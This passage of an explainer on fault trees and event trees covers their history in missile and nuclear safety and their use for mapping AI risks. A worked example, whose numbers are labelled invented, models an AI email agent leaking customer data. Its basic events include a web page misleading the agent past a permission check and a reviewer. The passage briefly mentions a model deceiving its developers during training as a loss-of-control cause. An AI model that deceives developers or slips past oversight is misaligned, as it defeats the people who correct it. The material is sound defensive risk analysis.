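# Event trees and fault trees for mapping AI risk pathways

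## What event trees and fault trees are

Event trees and fault trees are diagrams for working out how an accident can happen. A fault tree starts from the accident, which engineers call the top event, and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from an early mishap, called the initiating event, and works forward, branching wherever a safeguard may hold or fail, until every branch ends in an outcome. Both belong to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the engineering practice of listing accident scenarios and estimating how likely and harmful each one is. Engineers developed the diagrams for missiles and nuclear reactors. Researchers now apply them to risks from artificial intelligence (AI), such as criminals using an AI model to break into computer networks or an AI system that its operators can no longer stop.

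### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of danger, and harm is the injury or loss that results. Risk includes both the harm and the chance that the hazard will cause it. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The risk is great in a rowboat and small aboard the liner Queen Elizabeth, though the hazard is the same. The paper writes risk as a fraction, hazard over safeguards, which means that more safeguards shrink a risk but never bring it to zero. Knowledge of a hazard is also a safeguard, so a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who doesn't.

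To analyse a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what follows? The answers fill a table with one row for each scenario, and the whole table is the risk. In symbols,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does.

Many people define risk more briefly as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick think this is misleading, because multiplying the two hides the difference between an unlikely disaster and a likely but smaller loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths and one certain death both come to one expected death, but few people would plan for them the same way.

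In the middle column of the table, Kaplan and Garrick use "probability" to mean a degree of confidence given what one knows, not a count of how often something has happened. They can therefore assign a probability to an event that has never occurred. Under their formal definition, scenarios and damage without probabilities describe a hazard, not a risk. For AI, much of the dispute is over whether anyone can assign these probabilities.

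### One accident, backward and forward

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that in 1963 Bell, the telephone company whose engineers had devised the fault tree, used a household water heater as a simple illustration. A gas heater might have three protections. A thermostat turns the burner off when the water is hot enough, a separate cut-off closes the gas supply if the water gets much too hot, and a relief valve on the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high.

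A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the tank bursting, and works backward to its possible causes. Either the steel had corroded until ordinary pressure could split it, or the pressure rose beyond what sound steel can hold. Excess pressure requires both that the burner kept firing and that the relief valve stayed shut. The relief valve may have stayed shut because limescale sealed it, or because someone plugged it to stop a drip. The burner may have kept firing because the thermostat and the cut-off both failed, or because the gas valve they both operate had jammed open. The analyst can go on to ask why the gas valve jammed, and stops when a further step would add nothing useful. The causes at the bottom of the tree are called basic events. In a drawn fault tree, symbols called gates show whether an effect needs all of the causes beneath it or only one.

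An event tree works forward from a single mishap, such as a water heater's thermostat sticking and leaving the burner on. If the cut-off closes the gas, the household loses its hot water and has to pay for a repair. If the cut-off fails but the relief valve opens, hot water runs over the floor, and anyone who turns on a tap in the meantime may be scalded. If the relief valve fails too, the tank bursts, and what happens next depends on whether somebody is standing beside it.

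The starting point determines much of what the analyst finds. An analyst who works backward from the burst tank finds corrosion and the plugged valve, neither of which has anything to do with a sticking thermostat. Working forward from the thermostat leads to the scald, which doesn't belong in a tree about burst tanks. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, warns that a fault tree covers only one top event and the causes of it that the analyst considers realistic, not everything that can go wrong with a system.

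*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), an earlier manual for reactor analysts, summarizes the forward method as the question "What happens if--?" It compares the backward method to the reasoning of Sherlock Holmes, who starts with the evidence of a crime and reconstructs the events that led to it. Investigators of a shipwreck or an air crash also work backward. Analysts use a fault tree to reason the same way about an accident that has not happened yet.

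The literature uses "top-down" and "bottom-up" in different ways. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call the fault tree top-down and the event tree bottom-up, while Wellock calls the estimates that come out of fault trees bottom-up. Both usages make sense, because one draws a fault tree from the top but combines its numbers from the bottom. Calling fault trees "backward" and event trees "forward" avoids the confusion.

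### From missiles to reactors

Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the fault tree during the Cold War while studying the launch control system of Minuteman, the American intercontinental nuclear missile, for the US Air Force. One accident the analysts had to rule out was a launch that nobody had ordered. Ericson (1999) credits the technique to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell and dates it to about 1961; Boeing, which built on their work, dates it to 1962. According to Wellock, Bell's engineers combined the decision tree, a branching diagram already used by business scholars and military planners, with Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements. This produced a standard set of symbols for chains of failure, and analysts who learned them could identify the most likely routes to disaster from a diagram.

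Dave Haasl, an engineer at Boeing, recognised the method's value for safety work in 1963, and from 1964 the company applied it to the whole Minuteman system, as Ericson recounts. Engineers presented the first technical papers on it in Seattle in June 1965, and Boeing went on to use it in designing airliners. Early in NASA's Apollo programme, somebody calculated the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home, and the answer was unacceptably low. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that this put the agency off such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

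Nuclear regulators came to fault trees with a different problem, which was that nobody could say with any authority how likely a major reactor accident was. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. Wellock describes two attempts from the mid-1960s to estimate the likelihood of a major accident. One used very limited operating data and put it at no more than one in 500 years of operation, which would have meant up to two a year in a fleet of a thousand reactors. The other put it at one in between a hundred million and ten thousand trillion years. The regulatory staff decided that the estimates were useless.

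Nobody could estimate the risk from nuclear reactors by counting accidents either, because even by 1975 the United States had only about fifty commercial reactors in operation, and none had yet had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try another method. The work took three years, involved about sixty people plus consultants, and cost about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its document number. The study was meant to estimate the danger to the public realistically and compare it with dangers people already lived with, such as air crashes, dam failures and earthquakes.

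Rasmussen's team used the two trees together. An event tree began with an initial failure in the plant, such as a broken coolant pipe, and ran forward through each system meant to keep the core from melting or contain the radioactivity. The path split at each system according to whether the system worked, which produced thousands of possible accident paths. To estimate how likely a system was to fail, the team drew a fault tree backward from that failure to pumps, pipes, valves, operators' errors and maintenance mistakes. The team had data on these, so it could estimate how often an entire emergency system would fail even when it had no data on failures of the whole system. Finally, the analysts combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census figures, some 140,000 combinations, to calculate who would be hurt.

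The team estimated the chances of a range of outcomes. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected the most likely core melt to kill nobody. The chance of an accident that killed ten or more people soon afterwards was about one in three million, and for a thousand or more it was one in a hundred million. Six years later, Kaplan and Garrick cited the study's curves as probably the best-known example of what they meant by risk.

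Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls the study the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, although the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in 1979. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, treat it as the first large-scale application of both trees and say they draw inspiration from it. They also credit the nuclear industry with developing the fault tree, although Bell developed it. The study's approach is attractive because AI researchers also worry about catastrophes that have not happened, and Rasmussen's team had shown how to estimate the risk of one from the records of much smaller failures. But the team had records for components such as pumps and valves, and it is much less clear what the corresponding parts of an AI catastrophe would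 be.

### What researchers try to map in AI

AI risk pathways can start with misuse, accidents or loss of control. In misuse, someone intends harm and uses an AI model to help, as when a criminal group attacks a power grid or a terrorist tries to make a biological weapon. Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, an AI agent, which is a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, might delete a company's records during a routine clean-up. In loss of control, an AI system takes a course of action that people can no longer correct or stop. Jackson and colleagues, who wrote up a workshop of twenty-two specialists, cover only catastrophic misuse (cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) and parts of the loss-of-control problem.

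Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree that begins when a company releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can devise highly convincing phishing schemes, meaning fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords. The tree branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, then on whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they don't, on whether the attackers get into critical national infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid. For loss of control, they suggest a bow-tie diagram, which joins a fault tree and an event tree at one central event, here the moment when people lose effective control of a powerful agent. The left side shows causes, such as a model that deceives its developers during training, and barriers, such as adversarial testing. The right side shows the consequences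 and whatever might still limit them, such as an internationally coordinated shutdown.

Even these sketches show how dangers relate to each other, which more common ways of describing AI risk, such as lists, leave out. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a large catalogue of observed and proposed dangers, many of which overlap, as Jackson and colleagues point out. A list helps people avoid forgetting dangers, but it does not show whether two of them are alternatives or must occur together, which comes first, or what might prevent either. A list for the water heater would include "faulty thermostat" and "blocked relief valve" as separate items, and a reader could easily miss that the two together are far worse than either alone.

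The other is the capability score, the result of a test of what a model can do. Developers publish many of these, and Touzet and colleagues complain that most public attempts to estimate AI risk go little further. They see a capability as a source of risk rather than a risk itself, so a score belongs among the inputs to a risk model, which seems right. For a model that does very well on hard questions about viruses to lead to harm, someone has to want to cause harm, get access to the model, get past its refusals, and then succeed at a lot of practical work that no written test measures, all without the police noticing. The score would be the same whether the developer kept the model behind strict checks or let anybody download it, just as the depth of Kaplan and Garrick's sea is the same whatever boat is crossing it.

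It is not obvious how far analysts can rely on trees to describe AI risks. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can specify in advance most of the ways a system will fail, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that this holds for general-purpose models used in open-ended settings. Whether to put numbers on a tree is an older question. Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a fault tree is a qualitative model that people can choose to quantify. Researchers who want to use trees for AI disagree about whether to quantify them, and other researchers would not use trees at all.

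One view is that every branch should carry a probability, estimated by experts where there are no records, so that regulators can compare the total with the level of risk society has agreed to accept. Another is that the trees are useful as maps, because they show the bottlenecks through which most paths to harm must pass, and that precise figures add more false confidence than knowledge. A third is that fixed branches don't suit a world in which attackers, defenders and AI systems all change in response to one another, and that analysts should use models built around dependence and feedback instead.

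## How a fault tree is built and calculated

Engineers at first considered drawing fault trees an art. They later noticed that the trees that worked all followed the same basic rules, which Vesely and colleagues set out in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as NUREG-0492. The handbook grew out of a course that more than 200 of the Commission's staff and contractors had taken since 1975. Dave Haasl, the engineer who had seen the method's value at Boeing, was one of the teachers.

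The handbook's examples are mostly pumps, relays and motors, but the rules also work for software. Suppose a company has an AI agent that answers customers' emails and can look up their records, and the company wants to know how those records might leak. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

### The top event and the boundary

The analyst starts by choosing a top event that is neither too general nor too specific. The tree beneath "Something goes wrong with the agent" would never end, while "The agent emails a home address to a stranger" leaves out most of what the company is worried about. A few well-chosen top events can be enough. Vesely and colleagues report that analysts went over the whole Minuteman missile system by working through only three trees.

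The wording of the top event has to state what the fault is and when it occurs. Here the top event is "customer data leave the company through its AI agent or its logs in a given month". The logs are files where the software records what it has done, and they contain pieces of the customer records the agent has handled.

The analyst next sets the boundary of the system. Vesely and colleagues use a telephone as an example. If the bell is too quiet, the system can be the telephone alone, but if there is static on the line, it has to include the wires outside and perhaps the local exchange. In the data-leak example, the boundary includes the agent, the safeguards around it and the logs. A stolen laptop or a bribed employee falls outside it, so the final figure will be the chance of a leak by the two routes inside the boundary, not the company's total chance of losing data.

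The tree also has a lower boundary, which the handbook calls the limit of resolution. If the aim is to calculate a probability, Vesely and colleagues advise going down to the level at which failure data exist. The company can count how often its agent misreads an instruction but probably can't tell which part of the underlying model was responsible, so "the agent misreads an instruction" is a sensible basic event.

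### Immediate causes and gates

The analyst now asks what could bring about the top event, looking for its immediate causes rather than its original ones. The handbook calls this the "Think Small" rule, and a common exercise on the course shows why it matters. A pump fills a tank in 60 seconds. A pressure switch then cuts the current to a relay (an electrically operated switch), which stops the pump. If the pressure switch sticks, a timer cuts the current instead. Many students who try to explain a burst tank go straight to the pressure switch. They miss the possibility that the relay's contacts have jammed shut, which keeps the pump running whatever the pressure switch and the timer do. On the handbook's figures, the relay accounts for 86% of the chance of a burst.

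In the data-leak example, the top event has two immediate causes: either the agent sends data out, or a log file is open to the public. One is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate. For the agent to send data out, it must attempt a harmful action, and two safeguards must then fail. The first is a permission check, which is software that compares each action with a list of what the agent may do. The second is a human reviewer, who looks at whatever the check has let through. All three conditions are necessary, so they go under an AND gate. Finally, the agent may attempt a harmful action because it misreads an instruction, or because text on a web page misleads it, and this calls for another OR gate. Written as an outline, with the chance of each basic event in a month, the tree looks like this:

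- **Customer data leave the company** (OR)
  - A log file is publicly readable: 0.0005
  - The agent sends data out (AND)
    - The agent attempts a harmful action (OR)
      - It misreads an instruction: 0.02
      - Text on a web page misleads it: 0.01
    - The permission check fails: 0.1
    - The human reviewer misses the action: 0.2

Vesely and colleagues treat all other gates as special cases of AND and OR. A voting gate requires a minimum number of its inputs to occur, such as two failed sensors out of three. An INHIBIT gate passes a single cause only if a stated condition holds. For example, cold weather freezes a fuel line only below a certain temperature.

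Under the handbook's test for OR gates, the events beneath a gate should be more specific versions of the event above it. If one of them looks like a cause instead, the analyst has probably left out a second condition and needs an AND gate. In this example, the company takes the stricter view that data have left once the public can read them, so the log file is enough by itself and belongs under an OR gate. If data left only when somebody read them, the file would be a cause, and the company would need to put it under an AND gate with "an outsider finds the file".

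At an AND gate, one failure can change the probability of the next. The 0.2 for the reviewer therefore has to be the chance of missing a harmful action that the permission check has already let through. Those actions may well be subtler than most, so the reviewer's miss rate for harmful actions in general could be too low.

The analyst should also define all the inputs to a gate before developing any one of them, which makes it harder to overlook some inputs while following an interesting branch. Another rule is to assume "no miracles", meaning that the tree should not rely on a lucky coincidence to stop a failure. For example, a customer's records would not leak if the mail server happened to crash just as the agent was sending them out, but the analyst should not count on such a crash. Even so, Andrews and Lunt warn in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* that no set of rules guarantees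 correct logic, and a cause that nobody thought of will be missing from the tree however carefully the analyst draws it.

### The formulas for AND and OR

Two events are independent if neither makes the other more or less likely. For independent events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The second formula takes the chance that neither event happens and subtracts it from one. Both extend to any number of events by adding more factors. When the events are not independent, the rule for AND becomes

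P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the chance of B once A has happened. If B always follows A, the answer is simply P(A), which may be far more than the product of the two separate probabilities. The simple product is therefore too low whenever one cause can defeat two safeguards together.

With these formulas, the analyst can calculate the data-leak tree from the bottom up. The chance that the agent attempts a harmful action is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0298. Multiplying by 0.1 for the permission check and 0.2 for the reviewer gives 0.000596 as the chance that the agent sends data out. Combining this with 0.0005 for the log file gives 0.0010957 as the chance of a data leak, or about one month in 900.

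This works because each basic event appears only once in the tree. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, Ruijters and Stoelinga show what goes wrong when an event appears more than once. If both inputs to an AND gate are the same event, with a probability of 0.1, the output also has a probability of 0.1, but multiplying the inputs would give 0.01. The mistake is easier to make in a large tree, where the same power supply may appear under several pieces of equipment.

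### Minimal cut sets

The usual way around this problem is to find the minimal cut sets. A cut set is any collection of basic events that together bring about the top event, and it is minimal if all of them are needed. Analysts find the minimal cut sets by writing the tree as an equation in Boolean algebra, with + for OR and · for AND. Let M stand for the misread instruction, W for the web page, C for the failed check, R for the reviewer's miss, L for the log file and T for the top event. Then

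T = L + (M + W) · C · R

and multiplying out the bracket gives

T = L + M · C · R + W · C · R

The tree has three minimal cut sets: the open log file alone, a misread instruction with both safeguards failing, and a misleading web page with both safeguards failing. An open log causes a leak whether or not the agent also misreads an instruction, so L · M is not minimal and the algebra absorbs it into L. The algebra also replaces C · C with C, which removes the double counting that Ruijters and Stoelinga describe. Two engineers may draw quite different trees for the same system, as Andrews and Lunt point out, but if the logic is the same, the minimal cut sets will be too.

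To get a probability for each cut set, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of its events, again assuming independence. The chance of the top event is then approximately the sum over all the cut sets:

P(T) ≈ P(K₁) + P(K₂) + … + P(Kₙ)

where K₁ to Kₙ are the minimal cut sets. For the data leak this gives:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log file publicly readable | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 45% |
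| Misread instruction, check fails, reviewer misses | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.0004 | 36% |
| Misleading web page, check fails, reviewer misses | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.0002 | 18% |
| Total | | 0.0011 | |

The total is 0.4% higher than the exact figure of 0.0010957, because the sum counts a month twice if two cut sets occur in it. Engineers call this sum the rare-event approximation. An exact calculation would subtract the chance of each pair of cut sets occurring together, add back the chance of each triple, and so on. Andrews and Lunt calculate that a tree with 100,000 cut sets would have about five billion pairs and 170 trillion triples, in addition to all the larger groups.

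Vesely and colleagues write that the approximation is generally within 10% of the true figure when the chance of the top event is below 0.1, and that any error is an overestimate. It becomes inaccurate when failures are common. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent cut sets, each with a probability of 0.1. The probabilities sum to 1, but the true chance of the top event is 0.65.

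Even a small sum can be far too high if the cut sets overlap heavily. Suppose ten of them share one event with a probability of 0.01, and each also needs a different event with a probability of 0.5. The sum is 0.05, but the true chance can't be more than 0.01, since nothing happens without the shared event. This is seldom a problem in hardware trees because the failures are so rare. The most likely one in the pressure tank example has a probability of one in 10,000. Failures in a tree for AI can be much more likely, such as a human reviewer missing a fifth of harmful actions, and anyone using figures like that should check the sum against an exact calculation.

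Even in hardware, nobody expects estimates to several decimal places. Vesely and colleagues write that extreme precision "is not required (and is not believed!)". They want to know whether one component fails ten times as often as another. For many purposes, that level of precision would also be enough for the data-leak tree, whose inputs could support nothing more precise than "about one in a thousand per month".

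### Finding the bottlenecks

The cut sets are often more useful than the total. A cut set with only one event means that a single failure is enough to cause the top event, so engineers look for these first. In the data-leak example, the log file accounts for nearly half the risk, although it is by far the least likely of the five basic events. The agent's mistakes are much more common, but they cause a leak only if two safeguards also fail, and neither safeguard protects the log file.

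The handbook's design rule is therefore to get AND gates as close to the top of the tree as possible. Its example of a machine that breaks the rule is the family car, which many single failures can immobilise. The company could follow the rule by encrypting its logs. A leak through the log would then require both a publicly readable file and an exposed key. If the chance of an exposed key were one in a hundred, independently of the file, the probability of this cut set would fall from 0.0005 to 0.000005.

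The permission check and the reviewer are bottlenecks of another kind. Both appear in two of the three cut sets, so every harmful action by the agent has to get past both of them. Improving either safeguard reduces the risk from both misread instructions and misleading web pages. It would also reduce the risk from any new way of misleading the agent, as long as the attack still had to get past that safeguard.

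Engineers use importance measures to quantify such comparisons. *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis* (Lambert, 1975) describes several. Lambert wanted fault trees to help people decide what to repair or redesign.

The Fussell-Vesely importance of a basic event is the chance that at least one cut set containing it occurs, divided by the chance of the top event. Roughly, it is the share of the risk in which the event plays a part. For the permission check,

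(0.0004 + 0.0002) / 0.0011 ≈ 0.55

so about 55% of the risk involves a failure of the check, and a perfect check would remove that much. The shares for different events can add up to more than 100%, because one leak may involve three failures and counts toward the share of each.

The Birnbaum importance, which the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum introduced in 1969, is the chance of the top event if the basic event is certain to happen, minus the chance if it can't happen. If the permission check always failed, the two agent cut sets would come to 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.006, and the log file would bring the total to 0.0065. If the check never failed, only the log file's 0.0005 would remain. The Birnbaum importance of the check is therefore

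0.0065 − 0.0005 = 0.006

Lambert explains that this is also the chance that the system is in a state where the event determines whether the system fails. In this example, that state is a month in which the agent has attempted something harmful, the reviewer would miss it and the log is closed, so only the permission check can prevent a leak.

| Basic event | Probability | Fussell-Vesely | Birnbaum |
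|---|---|---|---|
| Log file publicly readable | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.999 |
| Permission check fails | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.006 |
| Reviewer misses the action | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| Agent misreads an instruction | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Web page misleads the agent | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The two measures rank the events differently because Birnbaum importance doesn't account for how likely the event itself is. The log file scores almost 1 because an open log causes a leak whatever else happens. But the file is already so unlikely to be open that keeping it closed would lower the probability of a leak by only 0.0005. If the company became careless and the file were open more often, the probability of a leak would rise by almost as much as the probability of the file being open. The check and the reviewer have the same Fussell-Vesely importance, but the check's Birnbaum importance is twice as high,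 so cutting its failure rate by one percentage point lowers the probability of a leak twice as much as cutting the reviewer's by one point.

Suppose the company can afford either to halve the permission check's failure rate or to remove the log file. Halving the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the contribution of the two agent cut sets and lowers the total from 0.0011 to 0.0008, a reduction of 27%. Multiplying the check's Birnbaum importance by the change in its failure rate gives the same reduction, 0.006 × 0.05 = 0.0003. Removing the log file lowers the total to 0.0006, a reduction of 45%. It is probably also cheaper, but neither importance measure accounts for cost.

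That conclusion depends on the numbers. If the reviewer missed more than a third of harmful actions instead of a fifth, halving the check's failure rate would reduce the risk more than removing the log. The company might have trouble telling which rate is right, because it would need to know about the harmful actions the reviewer missed. Even without numbers, the tree shows that the log file bypasses both safeguards.

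### Order, repair, partial failure and feedback

A standard fault tree is a simple model, and what it leaves out matters when people use it for AI. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends the method to teams that develop AI systems, but its *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* also lists drawbacks: trees for large systems become complex, and they can barely represent time.

The output of an AND gate does not depend on the order of events. In the data-leak example the order matters, because a reviewer who sees each action before it takes effect can stop a leak, while one who reads the actions the next morning can only report it. An analyst could easily draw the same tree for both cases. The handbook does include a PRIORITY AND gate, whose inputs must occur in a set sequence, but Vesely and colleagues thought engineers would seldom need it. Later researchers developed dynamic fault trees,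 which *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes as adding gates for events that happen in a given order or at the same moment. These trees are harder to calculate. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) points out that Boolean methods no longer suffice once the result depends on the order of failures.

In the simplest calculations, each component can also fail only once in the period, as Ruijters and Stoelinga explain, but an agent that misreads one instruction may misread others. If each harmful attempt has an independent 0.02 chance of getting past both safeguards, having five attempts in a month instead of one raises the chance that at least one succeeds to nearly 0.1.

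Analysts draw the tree as if nothing were repaired, though they can allow for simple repairs in the probabilities. Suppose a component fails unnoticed at a constant rate λ, and engineers test it at intervals of length T and fix it promptly. According to the handbook, its average probability of being broken is about λT/2 when λT is small. A permission check that breaks about once in 300 days would be broken 5% of the time with a test every 30 days, and a little over 1% with a test every week. When repairs depend on one another or happen in a complicated order, engineers use repairable fault trees. Some top events can't be repaired. Andrews and Lunt contrast a loss of production, which ends when someone repairs the machine, with an explosion. A data leak is more like the explosion, because closing the log file doesn't recover the leaked data.

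Partial failures are hard to represent in a standard fault tree because each event either happens or doesn't. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a valve that opens only part of the way. In the data-leak tree, leaking one email address and leaking a million customer records count as the same top event. The company could draw separate trees for small and large leaks, but it would have to choose a cutoff between them, and the agent's mistakes might not fall clearly on one side.

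Feedback is the hardest of these to add because a fault tree has no loops, so no effect can lead back to its own causes. But people respond to how well a safeguard works. If the company halves the permission check's failure rate to 0.05, the reviewer will see fewer harmful actions and may come to expect none. If the reviewer's miss rate then rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the two agent cut sets would total 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0006, the same as before the company improved the check.

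## How an event tree is built and joined to a fault tree

The data-leak fault tree ends when customer data leave the company, and it gives the chance of that as 0.0011 a month. An event tree covers what happens next. Some leaks do no harm, and others end with criminals using the records to empty bank accounts.

### Choosing the initiating event

In the data-leak example, the leak is the top event of the fault tree and becomes the initiating event of the event tree. Analysts usually give the initiating event a frequency, such as a number of times per year, and each branch after it a probability. This leak is rare enough that 0.0011 can serve as either its monthly frequency or its probability of happening in a given month.

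In a lecture on the method, Zio (2025) prescribes one event tree for each initiating event. A large plant has many initiating events. A 1983 Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide lists 36 disturbances for one common type of reactor and 41 for another. Analysts group events that call for the same response, so one tree can serve the whole group.

Minor initiating events can matter more than frightening ones. For generations, reactor engineers worried mainly about a burst pipe. The *Reactor Safety Study* indicated that most of the risk came from smaller, almost everyday upsets, according to the *PRA Procedures Guide* (2017) from BSEE, the US regulator of offshore drilling. Because these upsets happen so often, the safeguards against them have to be very reliable. Similarly, a company that drew an event tree only for the theft of its entire customer database might overlook the small leaks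 that do most of the damage.

Some AI risks may have no clear starting point. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) rejects event trees and bow-ties partly because people might lose control of AI systems gradually, without any single event triggering the loss. An analyst could still pick a starting point, such as the day a company stops reviewing what its agent does, but the choice would be somewhat arbitrary.

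### Listing the responses in order

The analyst next lists whatever could change the outcome. BSEE starts with the response the designers intended, follows it to a safe ending, and then goes back to consider what would happen if each step failed. In the data-leak example, the company should detect the leak within an hour and then stop it by closing the log file or withdrawing the email before anyone copies the records. If the company fails, the outcome depends on whether someone who has the data misuses it. The tree therefore branches three times, on detection, stopping and misuse. Misuse is a person's choice, so its probability is harder to defend.

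Branch points usually follow the order of events in time, though the NRC also allows an order based on which systems depend on which. The company can't stop a leak it hasn't noticed, so stopping comes after detection, and the path for an undetected leak goes straight to the question of misuse. If the company stops the leak, the path ends there because nobody has any data to misuse.

Suppose the company detects a leak within an hour with probability 0.7, and stops a detected leak with probability 0.9. If it doesn't stop the leak, somebody misuses the data with probability 0.5. These figures are invented, like those in the fault tree. The event tree has five paths:

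| Path | Calculation | Share of leaks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, stopped | 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.63 | Contained |
| Detected, not stopped, not misused | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.035 | Exposed only |
| Detected, not stopped, misused | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.035 | Misused |
| Undetected, not misused | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 | Exposed only |
| Undetected, misused | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 | Misused |

Adding the paths that end the same way, and multiplying by the 0.0011 leaks a month, gives the rate of each outcome:

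| Outcome | Share of leaks | Rate per month | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 0.63 | 0.00069 | 120 years |
| Exposed only | 0.185 | 0.00020 | 410 years |
| Misused | 0.185 | 0.00020 | 410 years |

A branching can have more than two branches. Offshore rigs have a blowout preventer, a stack of valves that can seal the well. In an emergency it may have to close on an empty hole, on drill pipe or on steel casing, and some of its valves can't close on all three. BSEE gives each case its own branch. The probabilities of these branches add up to one, and different branchings follow each. The company could likewise use separate branches for a leak of a single email address, a few thousand records or the whole database.

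### Why each probability depends on the path

The rule for calculating the frequency of a path is

F(path) = f × P(B₁) × P(B₂ | B₁) × P(B₃ | B₁ and B₂) × …

where f is the frequency of the initiating event and B₁, B₂ and B₃ are the branches along the path. Every probability also assumes that the initiating event has happened. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees*, a chapter of guidance from the US agency that runs many of the country's large dams, gives the same procedure: multiply along each path, then add across the paths. Adding is safe because a leak can follow only one path.

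The formula doesn't require the branches to be independent, but each probability has to be conditional on the outcomes of the earlier branches. The 0.9 for stopping a leak applies only to leaks that the company has detected. The company's records might show that it stops 63% of all leaks. If an analyst put 0.63 on the second branch, the share of contained leaks would be calculated as 0.7 × 0.63 = 0.441, which counts the missed detections twice.

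The same question can also have different answers on different paths. The example uses 0.5 for misuse whether or not the company detects the leak, which is convenient but doubtful. A company that knows about a leak can warn its customers and reset their passwords, while a thief whom nobody has noticed may have weeks to work with. Suppose the chance of misuse were 0.2 after a detected leak and 0.57 after an undetected one. The overall share would still be 0.185:

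0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.57 = 0.185

But better detection would help more. Raising the chance of detection from 0.7 to 0.9 would lower the share of leaks that end in misuse to 0.075, compared with 0.095 if the chance of misuse were 0.5 on both paths.

Large event trees are hard to fill in because each branching point needs, in principle, its own probability. A tree with n levels of yes-or-no branching can have up to 2ⁿ paths, so three levels allow eight paths, ten allow 1,024 and twenty allow more than a million. A full tree with ten levels has 1,023 branching points. Nobody has evidence for that many probabilities, so analysts have to decide which differences between paths they can ignore.

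Leaving out branches that make no difference can make an event tree much smaller. In an NRC example, a pipe breaks in an imaginary reactor, and four responses can each work or fail: reactor shutdown, a first emergency pump, a second emergency pump, and removal of the remaining heat. That allows sixteen paths. But if the reactor doesn't shut down, the analyst assumes damage whatever happens next, and if the first pump works, the second makes no difference. Only six paths remain, and four of them end in damage. When several trees end in the same way, analysts can also draw the shared part once and connect the paths from each tree to it.

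### Putting a fault tree under each branching

The event tree gives the company a 0.3 chance of missing a leak but no reason for it. To find the reasons, an analyst makes "the company does not detect the leak within an hour" the top event of a new fault tree. In the simplest version, an OR gate joins two causes:

- **The company does not detect the leak within an hour** (OR)
  - The alarm does not go off: 0.2
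  - The engineer on duty misses the alarm: 0.125

The second figure is the chance of missing an alarm that has gone off. The top event has a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.3, which the analyst enters on the branch. The analyst can then trace how a small improvement would affect the outcome. If a better alarm failed only one time in ten, the chance of detection would rise to 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.7875, and the share of leaks ending in misuse would fall from 0.185 to about 0.146.

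Rasmussen's team joined the trees this way, which Touzet and colleagues describe as typical. The fault trees supply the probabilities and also show which systems share parts. BSEE points out that if the branches were all independent, analysts could simply multiply their probabilities and would have less reason to study each failure in detail.

*Event-Tree Analysis Using Binary Decision Diagrams* (Andrews and Dunnett, 2000) illustrates two kinds of dependence with a gas leak on an offshore platform. Sensors should detect the gas, then two valves should isolate the leaking section and a third should release the pressure. If the sensors fail, none of the valves operates, so that branch of the event tree runs straight to the outcome. The same relay contacts also appear in three of the fault trees, but this dependence doesn't change the shape of the event tree, so an analyst has to compare the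 fault trees to find it.

The company could easily have such a shared part. If the engineer needs the same login system to read the alarm and to shut the agent down, one outage would prevent both detection and stopping. The analyst should put the outage in both fault trees under the same name, so that the calculation treats it as one event.

### The bow-tie

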